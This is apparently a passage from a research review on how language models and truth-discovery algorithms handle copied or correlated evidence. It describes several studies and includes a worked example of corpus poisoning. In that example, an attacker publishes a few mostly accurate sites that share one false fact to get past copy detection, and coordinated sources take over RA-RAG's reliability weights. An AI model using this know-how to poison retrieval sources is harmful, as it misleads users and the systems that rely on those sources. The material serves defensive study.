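Explicit guidance helped in some cases. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models a summary of the evidence arranged by source, then added a rule for weighing it. With the rule, the effect of shared ancestry on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 36 to 58 points, but the model's response to track records stayed near zero.

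*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports an even wider gap between how models check answers and how they use them. In more than ten million trials with twelve models from four families, the researchers asked each model to judge a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer supplied as outside evidence. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when checking. Repeated pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. But this discount does not show that a model can tell a copy from an independent confirmation, since both repeat the claim.

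Models can also miscount sources without becoming more confident. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models fictional claims with evidence arranged as a network, so that several paths could lead to one observation. It compared a single path, five paths to the same observation, and five paths to five separate observations. The evidence was worded the same way in both five-path conditions. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the claim.

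| Model | One observation, one path | One observation, five paths | Five observations, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B treated five paths to one observation almost like five observations. Qwen3-8B reported five sources instead of one, but its confidence fell slightly. GPT-5-mini counted correctly and also became less confident, although the extra paths gave it no reason to change its estimate. When the researchers included an observation against the claim, adding redundant paths on the supporting side raised the estimates of both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini. The models' verdicts did not change, but if a system stores claims above a set probability, the higher estimates could still push a claim past that threshold.

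### Training models to ignore repetition

Since instructions did not fully correct the bias towards repeated tables, Schuster and colleagues tried training. They used two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the teacher's original answer even after the researchers had repeated one of the tables. The training minimised

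L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R),

where U is a prompt that shows each table once, R is the same prompt with one table repeated, and D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition.

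The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private persons as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, using a prompt that also told it to consider credibility. When a claim from a government source was set against one with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the opposing claim came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

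This is a large improvement, and it carried over to kinds of source absent from training. But the repeated tables were exact copies, which a program could have deleted before they reached the model, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train or test on the harder case, in which an attacker rewords the false claim for every website.

Training can also make a model avoid repetition by reading less. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to explore evidence networks, rewarding correct verdicts and new sources and penalising repeated visits. The share of its steps that led back to evidence it had already seen fell by 37 percentage points, and its accuracy on fictional claims rose by 41.5 points. But it also stopped earlier, and when a claim had six separate sources, it reached about a third of them, compared with more than four-fifths before training. Training also lowered its accuracy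 on real scientific claims.

### Counting each source once

An operator might tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on problems with an exact correct answer. In each problem, two sources gave three reports each about something that was either true or false. Each report had an accuracy of 0.65. The prompt gave the starting probability, the source of each report and how strongly the errors in reports from the same source were correlated.

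All three reports count in full when their correlation is 0, and the second and third add nothing when it is 1.

The model was instructed to use only the earliest report from each source. Suppose a claim starts with even odds and all six reports support it. A model following this rule would then use only two of them, whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between one source's errors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
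|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Correct probability | 0.976 | 0.892 | 0.829 | 0.775 |
| Probability under the rule | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

The effective-number formula would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the middle columns, which is slightly too high, because it assumes normally distributed errors. The rule is correct for pure copies, but at a correlation of zero it discards four useful reports and leaves the probability 0.2 too low.

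Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not need the instruction. Across 2,976 problems, their unaided answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two cases for Opus and one for Sol. When Shao and colleagues added the instruction, both models followed it in every problem. At a correlation of zero, this raised their mean squared error from almost zero to 0.044, or a typical error of about 0.21.

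Obeying a rule and gaining from it differ because the gain depends on how the model would have answered otherwise:

gain = error without the instruction − error with the instruction.

If a model follows the instruction perfectly, its error equals the rule's error. The instruction therefore helps such a model only if the model's error without it was larger than the rule's. Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so they took on all of the rule's error when they followed it.

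Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also followed the rule closely when instructed to, but unaided it gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. At a correlation of 1, it treated three such reports as worth about 2.9 independent ones, when they were worth one. The instruction therefore helped when reports were close to copies and hurt when they were not.

| Haiku's mean squared error, by correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
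|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| With the instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

The instruction reduced GPT-6 Luna's average error from 0.079 to 0.065, even though Luna didn't follow it. Luna's answers tended to stay near the starting probability, as if it had paid too little attention to the reports. At a correlation of zero, the rule's answer differed from the starting probability in 415 problems, and Luna gave the rule's answer in only one of them. Ranking the models by how well they followed the instruction would have given the opposite order from ranking them by how much they improved.

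These differences may not be due to model size alone, because Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning settings off. Two older open models overcounted even more than Haiku. Qwen2.5-32B treated three fully dependent reports as worth about 3.4 independent ones, and Gemma-3-27B treated them as worth about 5.5.

Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may still add something. It did less harm than the strict rule, and almost none to any of the four commercial models, but it also helped Haiku much less when reports were fully dependent. The researchers also calculated that, when errors are independent, taking the majority of each source's three reports would have less than half the error of keeping the earliest one. Keeping the earliest report also lets someone who controls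 the order of arrival choose which report counts.

Opus and Sol also handled rewording correctly. Replacing one report with a paraphrase of another changed their answers by almost the same amount as replacing it with an exact copy, differing by at most 0.0006. But the prompt identified the origin of every report, so the models did not have to discover that one was a copy.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description of how dependent the reports were. On 998 problems, Opus matched the answer based on full information 319 times and Sol 435 times. Both had matched it every time when given the numbers. They could hardly have matched it exactly without them, and Opus still gave related reports roughly the right weight. At a correlation of 0.3, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, where the correct figure is 1.70. However,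 the prompt still listed which reports shared a source, information that an attacker who posts five articles about Pellow Valves would leave out.

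## How does truth-discovery research detect copying?

Bara proved that one cannot tell from the reports on a single claim whether they are copies, so database researchers look for copying in the other claims that the same sources make. Their field, *truth discovery*, covers methods for estimating which of several conflicting values is true and how reliable each source is. The data is usually a table of values that many sources give for many items, such as flight departure times or book authors. Each item has one true value and many possible false ones.

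Berti-Equille and colleagues compare copy detection to the way a teacher spots cheating in a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who both give the right answer have probably both learned it. If they give the same wrong answers to several questions, one has probably copied, because each question has several wrong answers and pupils working alone are unlikely to keep choosing the same ones.

### Shared mistakes

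*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a Bayesian test that uses three numbers. The first is the error rate ε, the probability that a source gets a value wrong when it finds the value for itself. The second is n, the number of possible false values for each item. The third is the copy rate c, the probability that a copier takes a given value from the other source instead of finding it separately. The simplest version assumes that all sources have the same error rate and that a source that makes a mistake is equally likely to give any of the n false values.

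Two independent sources both give the true value with probability (1 − ε)². They both give a particular false value with probability (ε/n)², and there are n false values, so they share a false value with probability n(ε/n)² = ε²/n. They differ with the remaining probability, D = 1 − (1 − ε)² − ε²/n.

If one source copies from the other, the copier takes the other's value with probability c, and that value is true with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the copier finds its own value, and the formulas for independent sources apply.

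| Values the two sources give | If independent | If one copies from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − ε)² | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² |
| Same false value | ε²/n | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n |
| Different values | D | (1 − c)D |

Dividing the last column by the middle one shows how much likelier each outcome is under copying. The ratio is 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) for a shared true value, 1 − c + cn/ε for a shared false value, and 1 − c for different values. With an error rate of 0.2, 100 possible false values and a copy rate of 0.8, the numbers are:

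| Values the two sources give | If independent | If one copies from the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Independent sources give the same true value for most items, so another shared true value is very weak evidence of copying. They give the same false value for only one item in 2,500, while a copier and its original do so for about one in six. One shared false value is therefore as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared true values. One item on which the sources differ offsets the evidence from nearly nine shared true values.

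To combine the evidence, the test multiplies the starting odds of copying by the ratio for each item:

odds = starting odds × 1.2^(shared truths) × 400^(shared mistakes) × 0.2^(differences).

Suppose two websites each list the founding years of the same ten companies. They agree on eight and differ on two, and the initial probability of copying is 0.2. A filter that measured only overlap would score the pair at 80% in every row below.

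| False years among the eight shared ones | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Over 0.999 |

The ratio of 400 holds only if there are many possible mistakes, all equally likely. With ten possible false values it falls to about 40, and with two to about 8. Some mistakes are also much more common than others. If half of the sources that misdate Pellow Valves swap two digits and write 1978, a shared 1978 is only about 8 times as likely with copying as without it. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extension that replaces 1/n with the probability that two mistaken sources make the same mistake.

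### Discounted votes

Once the test has found probable copiers, the system could simply ignore them, but a copier may have checked some values or found them for itself. Dong and colleagues instead count the sources for a value one at a time. Each source's vote is the probability that it found the value independently of all the sources already counted:

I(S) = Π (1 − c × P(S, S₀)),

where the product runs over the earlier sources S₀, and P(S, S₀) is the probability that one of the two copies from the other.

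If copying is certain and the copy rate is 0.8, the first source counts for 1 vote, the second for 0.2 and the third for 0.04. Each further copier has a fifth of the previous one's weight, so ten copies and a thousand copies both count for about 1.25 votes in total. The effective number of related reports has a similar upper limit, though that limit comes from a different model.

Two independent sources therefore outvote any number of detected copies, but a single independent source loses 1 to 1.25. Pellow Valves has two genuine pages, so 1987 would beat 1947 by 2 votes to 1.25 even against a thousand planted copies. If the genuine pages also look like copies of each other, though, they count for only 1.2 votes and 1947 wins.

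When copying is uncertain, the votes fall more slowly. If each pair of sources has a 0.4 probability of copying, three sources count for approximately 1 + 0.68 + 0.46, or 2.14 votes. An exact calculation that considers every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of sources, so the approximation is necessary for large groups. Dong and colleagues prove that the approximation never overstates the exact count by more than half.

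### Estimating everything at once

To recognise shared mistakes, the system must know which values are false, but to work out which values are false, it needs to know who copied. Dong and colleagues resolve this by repeating three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources, using the current estimates of which values are true.
2. Discount the votes accordingly and estimate again which values are true.
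3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true, and give accurate sources more weight in the next round.

A variant of the earlier example about researchers' employers illustrates the method. Source 1 is right about everyone, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3. In the table, MS is Microsoft, MSR is Microsoft Research, UW is the University of Washington and UWisc is the University of Wisconsin.

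| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A plain vote gives the wrong employers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. The system starts with a version of its method that treats all sources as equally accurate. In the first round it has no estimate of which values are true, so it treats any large overlap as a sign of copying. It puts the probability of copying at 0.99 for each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5, and at 0.87 for sources 1 and 2, which share three values. For Halevy, Google gets 1.3 votes to the University of Washington's 1.24, and DeWitt's true employer wins by the same small margin.

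In the second round, sources 1 and 2 appear to share only true values, so their probability of copying falls to 0.18. The other three now appear to share mistakes, and their probabilities stay high. Google's lead grows to 1.85 votes against 1.25, and the answers stop changing with four of the five correct. (These are the paper's own figures. The settings in the worked case above would give different ones.)

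The first round was close. If sources 1 and 2 had looked as dependent as the other three, Google would have received only 1.21 votes and lost. The next round would then have treated the copied values as true.

Carey's employer is still wrong at this point, because the three dependent sources have 1.25 votes for BEA while UCI and AT&T have one each. Adding accuracy corrects this. For independent sources, the weight of a source with accuracy A is

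W = nA / (1 − A),

and the system multiplies the weights of all the sources that give the same value. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, apply this to the first three sources, with accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and five possible false values. The weights are about 162 for UCI, 7.5 for AT&T and 3.3 for BEA, which gives UCI a probability of about 0.9. For possible copiers, the system raises W to the power I(S), so a source that contributes a fifth of a vote has a correspondingly small effect.

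When the system has to estimate the accuracies itself, it starts all five sources at 0.8. UCI overtakes BEA in the fourth round, and the system stops after eleven rounds. Its final estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, very close to the sources' actual shares of correct values (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2).

The system must consider copying from the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied source can win the early votes, and the system then accepts its mistakes as true and loses the evidence of copying. In simulations by Dong and colleagues where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote.

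A method can detect copying and still favor the copied values. In another simulation, ten independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, and nine more sources copied one of them. The method detected the copying, but the independent sources agreed so rarely that the copied values still had slightly more support. The method then raised its estimates of the copiers' accuracy, and their values gradually came to dominate the results. Adding more independent sources solved the problem.

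The version that doesn't account for source accuracy always settles on an answer, but the one that does can alternate between answers. This happens because a change in which answer appears true can reverse which source appears to have copied the other. The program stops when it detects such a cycle.

### Who copied from whom

The basic test treats both sources alike, so it cannot identify the copier. Comparing accuracy can help, because if B copies from A, the values they share should be about as accurate as A's values overall.

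Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 50%, with 100 possible false values and a copy rate of 0.8. If nine of ten shared values are true, B is about 18 times more likely to have copied from A than A from B. If only five are true, A is about 250 times more likely to have copied from B than B from A. When both sources are equally accurate, this comparison can't show which one copied the other.

*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) adds clues from formatting and completeness. For example, suppose a bookshop lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar". A second shop puts surnames first, a third puts them last, and one of those two also misspells Pete Loshin's first name as "Peter". The first shop probably copied its entries from the other two, because a shop that typed its own would usually stick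 to one style.

It remains hard to determine which source copied from which. In simulated chains, where each source copied from the one before, the 2009 method detected all the direct copying but got the direction right only 18% of the time.

### Partial and indirect copying

A copier may take only some of a source's entries, so which details agree can be better evidence of copying than how many agree. In one example from Dong and colleagues, two sources give four details about each of the same five objects, and they agree on 12 of the 20 details. If the agreements are scattered across all five objects, the data are only 1.4 times more likely under copying than under independence. If the sources agree on every detail of three objects and on none for the other two, the data are 188 times more likely under copying, because a copier often takes whole entries. A model that treats every detail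 separately gives a ratio of 0.07 in both cases, so it misses the copying in the second.

Sources can also share mistakes without copying directly from each other. If C copies from B and B copies from A, then C also repeats A's mistakes. Two sources that both copy from A will look like copiers of each other. To find the direct links, the 2010 method starts with the relationships that explain the most about the others. It then drops any remaining pair that shares no more than those relationships can explain.

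Dong and colleagues tested this on 18 weather websites, collecting data on 30 American cities about every 45 minutes for a day. They compared the results with a list of 14 copying relationships. *Precision* is the share of detected relationships that were on the list, and *recall* is the share of listed relationships that the method detected.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 test | 0.50 | 0.43 |
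| 2010 test, each pair separately | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 2010 test, all pairs together | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Considering all pairs together removed 23 of the 26 false links that the pairwise test had found. However, only five of the 14 relationships on the list came from statements on the websites or links in their code. The researchers inferred the other nine partly from the large amount of data the websites shared, which the method also looks for, so the scores may be too high.

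The data did not include two of the weather sites' suppliers, because the researchers could not collect from them. When originals are missing, a detector can report direct copying between websites that only share a supplier. This error does little harm when counting votes, because the websites are still not independent. In simulations of the 2009 method with at least 50 sources, hidden originals and chains of copying did not reduce its accuracy in choosing true values.

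### Copying over time

A source's update history can show copying that a single snapshot doesn't. Suppose Pellow Valves appoints a new director in March and replaces her in May. One website posts her name in April. Another posts it in June, when the company would have given her successor's name to anyone who checked. The second website probably copied the first.

Late updates don't prove copying, because some honest websites are slow. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) therefore estimates how many changes each source picks up, how often its updates are correct, and how quickly it makes them. The paper then uses a *hidden Markov model*, which infers a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of observations. Each pair of sources can be in one of five states. Either the two are independent, or one of them is a copier, which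 is either copying at that moment or making its own updates. The model assumes that a copier usually remains one, so it can detect a source that copies only occasionally. In a small constructed example, one source copied from another in 2003 and 2007. The model put the probability of copying at 1 in those years and at no more than 0.43 in any other.

The researchers also collected data once a week for eight weeks from 12 websites that listed restaurants in Manhattan. The websites removed 467 restaurants or marked them as closed. The researchers telephoned all of them and found that 280 had really closed. The F-measure in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

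| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every removed restaurant as closed | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Vote each week | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Consider the quality of sources | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Consider quality and copying | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The weekly vote did worse than it appears here, because it also counted only 1,192 of the 5,269 restaurants as ever having existed. Most of the improvement came from accounting for source quality, and accounting for copying added just one point to the F-measure.

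The model found copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of websites, but there was no list of actual copiers to check the results against. Some of the evidence is consistent with copying. For example, one suspected copier, FoodBuzz, used many different address formats and added restaurants that had already closed.

Each restaurant had only two possible values, open or closed, so a shared mistake was much weaker evidence of copying than a shared false author would be. In simulations with two values per item, a test that used only the latest snapshot had an average F-measure of 0.25 for detecting copying. Using update histories greatly improved detection, but the method still sometimes mistook two sources that copied from the same original for copiers of each other. It could also mistake an independent source for a copier when all the sources were very good, because their histories were so alike.

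### Correlation without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes because they work the same way. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) studies programs that extract facts from web pages. Two programs with similar rules may misread the same sentence even though neither copies the other.

Their method gives each source two rates. The recall r is the probability that the source states a given true claim, and the false-positive rate q is the probability that it states a given false one. If three independent sources with the same rates state a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by r³/q³. If the sources are related, the method replaces r³ with the probability that all three state a given true claim, and q³ with the probability that all three state a given false one. The table shows four cases with r = 0.6 and q = 0.2, for a claim that starts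 with even odds.

| How the three sources are related | Factor | Value | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (r/q)³ | 27 | 0.96 |
| Exact copies | r/q | 3 | 0.75 |
| Same truths, separate mistakes | r/q³ | 75 | 0.99 |
| Separate truths, same mistakes | r³/q | 1.08 | 0.52 |

In the third row, agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if the sources were independent, because they tend to find the same true claims but seldom make the same mistake. The last row resembles collusion between publishers who do their own reporting but agree on which falsehoods to print. Their agreement is almost worthless as evidence, weaker even than agreement between exact copies.

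The method also handles sources that seldom overlap. If one program reads the text of a page and another reads only its fact box, the second program's failure to report a claim from the text should not count against that claim. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a more deliberate kind of negative dependence, in which one film reviewer always contradicts another and so cancels the other's vote.

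In a small example by Pochampally and colleagues, five programs extracted ten claims from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page, six of which were correct. Four programs wrongly reported that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts. A method that treated the programs as independent gave this claim a probability of 0.62, while one that accounted for their correlations gave it 0.37. Across all ten claims, majority voting had an F-measure of 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the method that assumed independence and 0.91 for the one that used correlations.

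The researchers calculated the rates from the same ten facts they used to measure the result, so the example shows how the method works but not how well it would do on new facts. They also report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three real data sets.

The method of Pochampally and colleagues is harder to use in practice because it needs facts whose truth is already known, whereas the 2009 method needs only the sources' own data. The number of rates to estimate also doubles with each additional source. Five sources require 62 rates, including those for single sources, and twenty require more than two million. Pochampally and colleagues therefore offer approximations that use fewer rates.

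### Results for online bookshops

The main real-world test of the 2009 method used author lists from 877 bookshops on the website AbeBooks. The shops had 24,364 listings for 1,263 computer-science books. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% | 0.2 seconds |
| Source accuracy only | 79% | 1.1 seconds |
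| Copying only | 83% | 28 seconds |
| Accuracy and copying | 87% | 186 seconds |
| Accuracy, copying and similar values | 89% | 198 seconds |

Considering copying helped more than considering accuracy, although each percentage point is a single book. In a larger comparison that supports this result, the plain vote and the method that considers both accuracy and copying gave different answers for 143 books. The combined method was right on 119 of them, the plain vote was right on 15, and both were wrong on the other 9.

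This is good evidence about finding true values but weaker evidence about finding copiers, because nobody knew which shops had copied. The method flagged 508 pairs of shops as likely to be dependent. The 2010 method found 1,553 probable copying pairs when it tested the shops two at a time, but only 465 when it analysed them together. Some shops may also have made the same mistakes independently. The plain vote's most common error was leaving out authors, and two shops could easily shorten the same list in the same way.

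Widely copied shops were not especially reliable. Ten shops each had more than ten probable copiers, and a vote among those ten shops gave the right authors for only 58% of the books.

Dong and colleagues (2015) cite a 2013 comparison on two other sets of web data, which also found advantages in considering both the accuracy of sources and copying between them. The method takes a lot of computing time because it has to examine pairs of sources, and 877 shops form about 384,000 pairs. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that detecting copying can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower, and they propose a faster algorithm.

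### Sources built to deceive

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against deliberate falsification. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added a group of planted sources that all gave the same false value for each target item. For the other items, one planted source, the leader, gave its own values. The rest copied the leader's values some or all of the time and otherwise picked values at random. The researchers added planted sources until the false values won or there were 1,000 planted sources.

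| Leader's accuracy on other items | Share of those values copied | Target items | Planted sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1,000 were not enough |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | No more than 100 |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 100% | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |

Crude copying fails completely, but four planted sources are enough if they are accurate about nearly everything else and differ from one another now and then. The ratios from the worked case show why. Suppose a planted source and its leader cover 100 items. They share one false value and 79 true ones, and differ on 20. Multiplying the ratios gives

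400 × 1.2⁷⁹ × 0.2²⁰ ≈ 0.0000076,

so the data are about 130,000 times likelier if the sources are independent. The random differences hide the copying, because the test expects a copier's own values to be mostly right and therefore to match the original's. The planted sources' accuracy on the other items also gives their votes more weight.

With five shared false values and 75 shared true ones, the same calculation makes copying about 93,000 times as likely as independence. The test is therefore much better at stopping a campaign that plants many falsehoods than one that plants a single falsehood. An attacker who wants to change only the founding year of Pellow Valves could publish a few mostly accurate company directories, add some random errors to each, and give 1947 in all of them.

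## Do copy-detection methods work on retrieval corpora?

Copy-detection methods do not transfer easily to retrieval corpora. They judge sources by comparing many of their claims, but a planted page may make only one. When most of the pages on a subject are planted, these methods can misclassify the genuine pages as copies. Most adaptations proposed so far for language models either do not account for copying or rely on another method to detect it first.

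### Tables and web pages

Truth discovery methods need a clean table of the values each source gives for each item, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes how to prepare one. Most methods allow each source one value per item, so someone has to choose when a source gives several. Equivalent values, such as 29,029 feet and 8,848 metres, also have to be put in the same form. On a retrieval corpus, a language model would have to extract the values from free text, and its mistakes would enter the table. If it misread two independent pages in the same way, they would appear to share a mistake, which the copy test treats as strong evidence of copying.

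| What copy detection needs | What a retrieval corpus offers |
|---|---|
| Values that a program can match exactly | Free text in varied wording and units |
| Many items that both sources cover | Perhaps one page per website on the subject |
| Sources with lasting identities | New domains and accounts at little cost |
| Many possible mistakes, all about equally likely | Often true of years and names, but not of yes-or-no claims |
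| Separate decisions about whom to copy | One attacker who writes all the planted pages |
| Reliable update times | Dates that the publisher can set |
| Copiers who do not adapt | Attackers who can study the detector |

The designer also has to decide whether a source is a website or a single page. Liu and colleagues point out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. The basic copy test gives each pair of sources a single probability of copying. If a newspaper reprints an agency's account of how Pellow Valves began but interviews the director about exports, the test discounts both stories equally. Treating each page as a source would avoid this, but most pairs would then share only one or two claims.

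Dong and colleagues also restrict their basic method to "good" sources, which are more likely to give the true value for an item than any particular false one. With 100 possible false values, this assumption is weak, because a source that is right just over 1% of the time qualifies. An attacker's company directory easily meets this standard on average, even if it always gives the same false value for the one item that matters to the attacker.

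Lasting source identities matter for copy detection because evidence of copying builds up over many claims. If a detector links five websites through their shared mistakes, the attacker can abandon them and register five more with no record of past claims.

### When the planted claim wins the first vote

The copy test multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 for each shared true value and by 400 for each shared false one, at the settings used earlier (an error rate of 0.2, 100 possible false values and a copy rate of 0.8). So its result depends on which values it treats as false, and an attacker can influence that.

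Suppose five planted pages, each on its own new domain, give 1947 as the year Pellow Valves was founded, and the two genuine pages give 1987. The seven websites have no other claims to compare, and each pair starts with a 0.2 probability of copying. In a plain first vote, 1947 wins by five to two, so the system takes it as true. Two planted pages that share this date then look no more suspicious than two accurate sources, and their probability of copying rises only to 0.23. The two genuine pages appear to share a mistake, so their probability rises to 0.99.

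| | System takes 1947 as true | System takes 1987 as true |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of copying between two planted pages | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Probability of copying between the genuine pages | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Discounted votes for 1947 | 3.46 | 1.26 |
| Discounted votes for 1987 | 1.21 | 1.82 |

In each column, the discounted vote returns the year the system started with. If that year is wrong, repeating the steps does not correct it. The result also looks very certain. If the system treats every source as 80% accurate, a lead of 3.46 votes to 1.21 gives odds of more than 700,000 to 1 in favour of 1947.

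Dong and colleagues' method is meant to avoid this problem by treating any large overlap as suspicious in the first round. That helped in their example of researchers' employers, where the sources overlapped to different degrees. Here, the planted pages all agree completely with one another, and so do the two genuine pages. The test therefore discounts all these pairs at the same rate, and unless the discount is total, the five planted pages still count for more than the two genuine ones.

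### Breaking the circle

With a trusted answer from elsewhere, the system could use the right-hand column. But the ratio of 400 applies only if 1947 is certainly false, and real records contain errors. Suppose a register that is right 99% of the time gives 1987, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the 100 false years. Finding 1947 on two pages then multiplies the odds of copying by about 25. The ratio is lower because two independent pages that agreed on 1947 would be good evidence that the register was wrong.

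Even so, 25 is enough here for the genuine pages to outvote the five planted ones. It raises the probability of copying between two planted pages to 0.86 and cuts the five pages to about 1.45 votes in total. The genuine pages have about 1.82 votes, not counting the register's.

An operator who can look up a claim in a register hardly needs a vote among websites. Trusted answers are more useful for detecting copying that also affects claims no register covers. The operator could check a sample of each website's claims against good records, look for mistakes that websites share, and give those websites' votes less weight on all claims. This works only if the attacker's websites share mistakes on something the operator can check.

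An attacker who plants many false claims takes that risk. Suppose the five planted websites are small directories that share ten false founding years. Nine win their votes, but the tenth concerns a famous company, and the system recognises it as false. The odds of copying between two of the directories become

0.25 × 1.2⁹ × 400 ≈ 516,

a probability of 0.998. The one recognised mistake reduces the five directories to 1.25 votes on all ten companies.

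The correct year, 1987, may still lose. If the two genuine websites have nothing else to compare, they still appear to share a mistake about Pellow Valves and together count for 1.21 votes, so 1947 wins narrowly. If they differ on three other items, the odds that one copied the other fall from 100 to 0.8, and together they count for 1.64 votes. The correct year then wins, and the next round no longer treats it as a mistake. Detection can therefore depend on how much the genuine websites have published as well as on how carelessly the attacker worked.

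### RA-RAG and cross-checking

RA-RAG, a system by Hwang and colleagues, applies another part of truth discovery to retrieval by estimating how reliable each source is. It searches each source separately and has a language model answer from the three best documents. A checking model substitutes "I don't know" for any answer the documents do not support, and another model groups answers that mean the same thing.

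Before the system goes into use, it answers a set of test questions in this way and scores each source by how often it agrees with the winning answer. It then converts the score w into a weight,

v = Nw − 1,

where N is the number of sources. A source that agrees with the winner only one time in N gets no weight. With nine sources, a score of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1.

For each question, RA-RAG queries sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

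The procedure does not model copying, but Hwang and colleagues did test it against hostile sources. They used nine sources, of which up to seven gave false information 90% of the time and the rest gave correct information 90% of the time. Each source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. The last row uses the sources' actual reliability instead of an estimate.

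| Hostile sources among nine | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Equal votes | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted votes with known reliability | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as if it had known each source's reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were hostile. But the hostile sources chose their wrong answers independently. The researchers generated nine wrong answers for each question, and each source that gave false information picked one at random. Two such sources therefore chose the same wrong answer only one time in nine, while honest sources agreed on the right one.

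Coordinated sources would probably reverse the result, making the system rely on the attacker's sources and ignore the honest ones. If all seven gave the same answers, they would win nearly every vote on the test questions, score close to 1 and receive weights close to 8. Each honest source would agree with the winner about a tenth of the time and get a weight of about −0.1.

According to Chang and Zhang, methods that estimate error rates without known answers, such as the widely used Dawid–Skene model, measure how closely each source follows a hidden pattern in the answers. They work only if the sources' errors are independent given that pattern. Even then, treating the pattern as the truth is an assumption that can't be tested from the answers alone.

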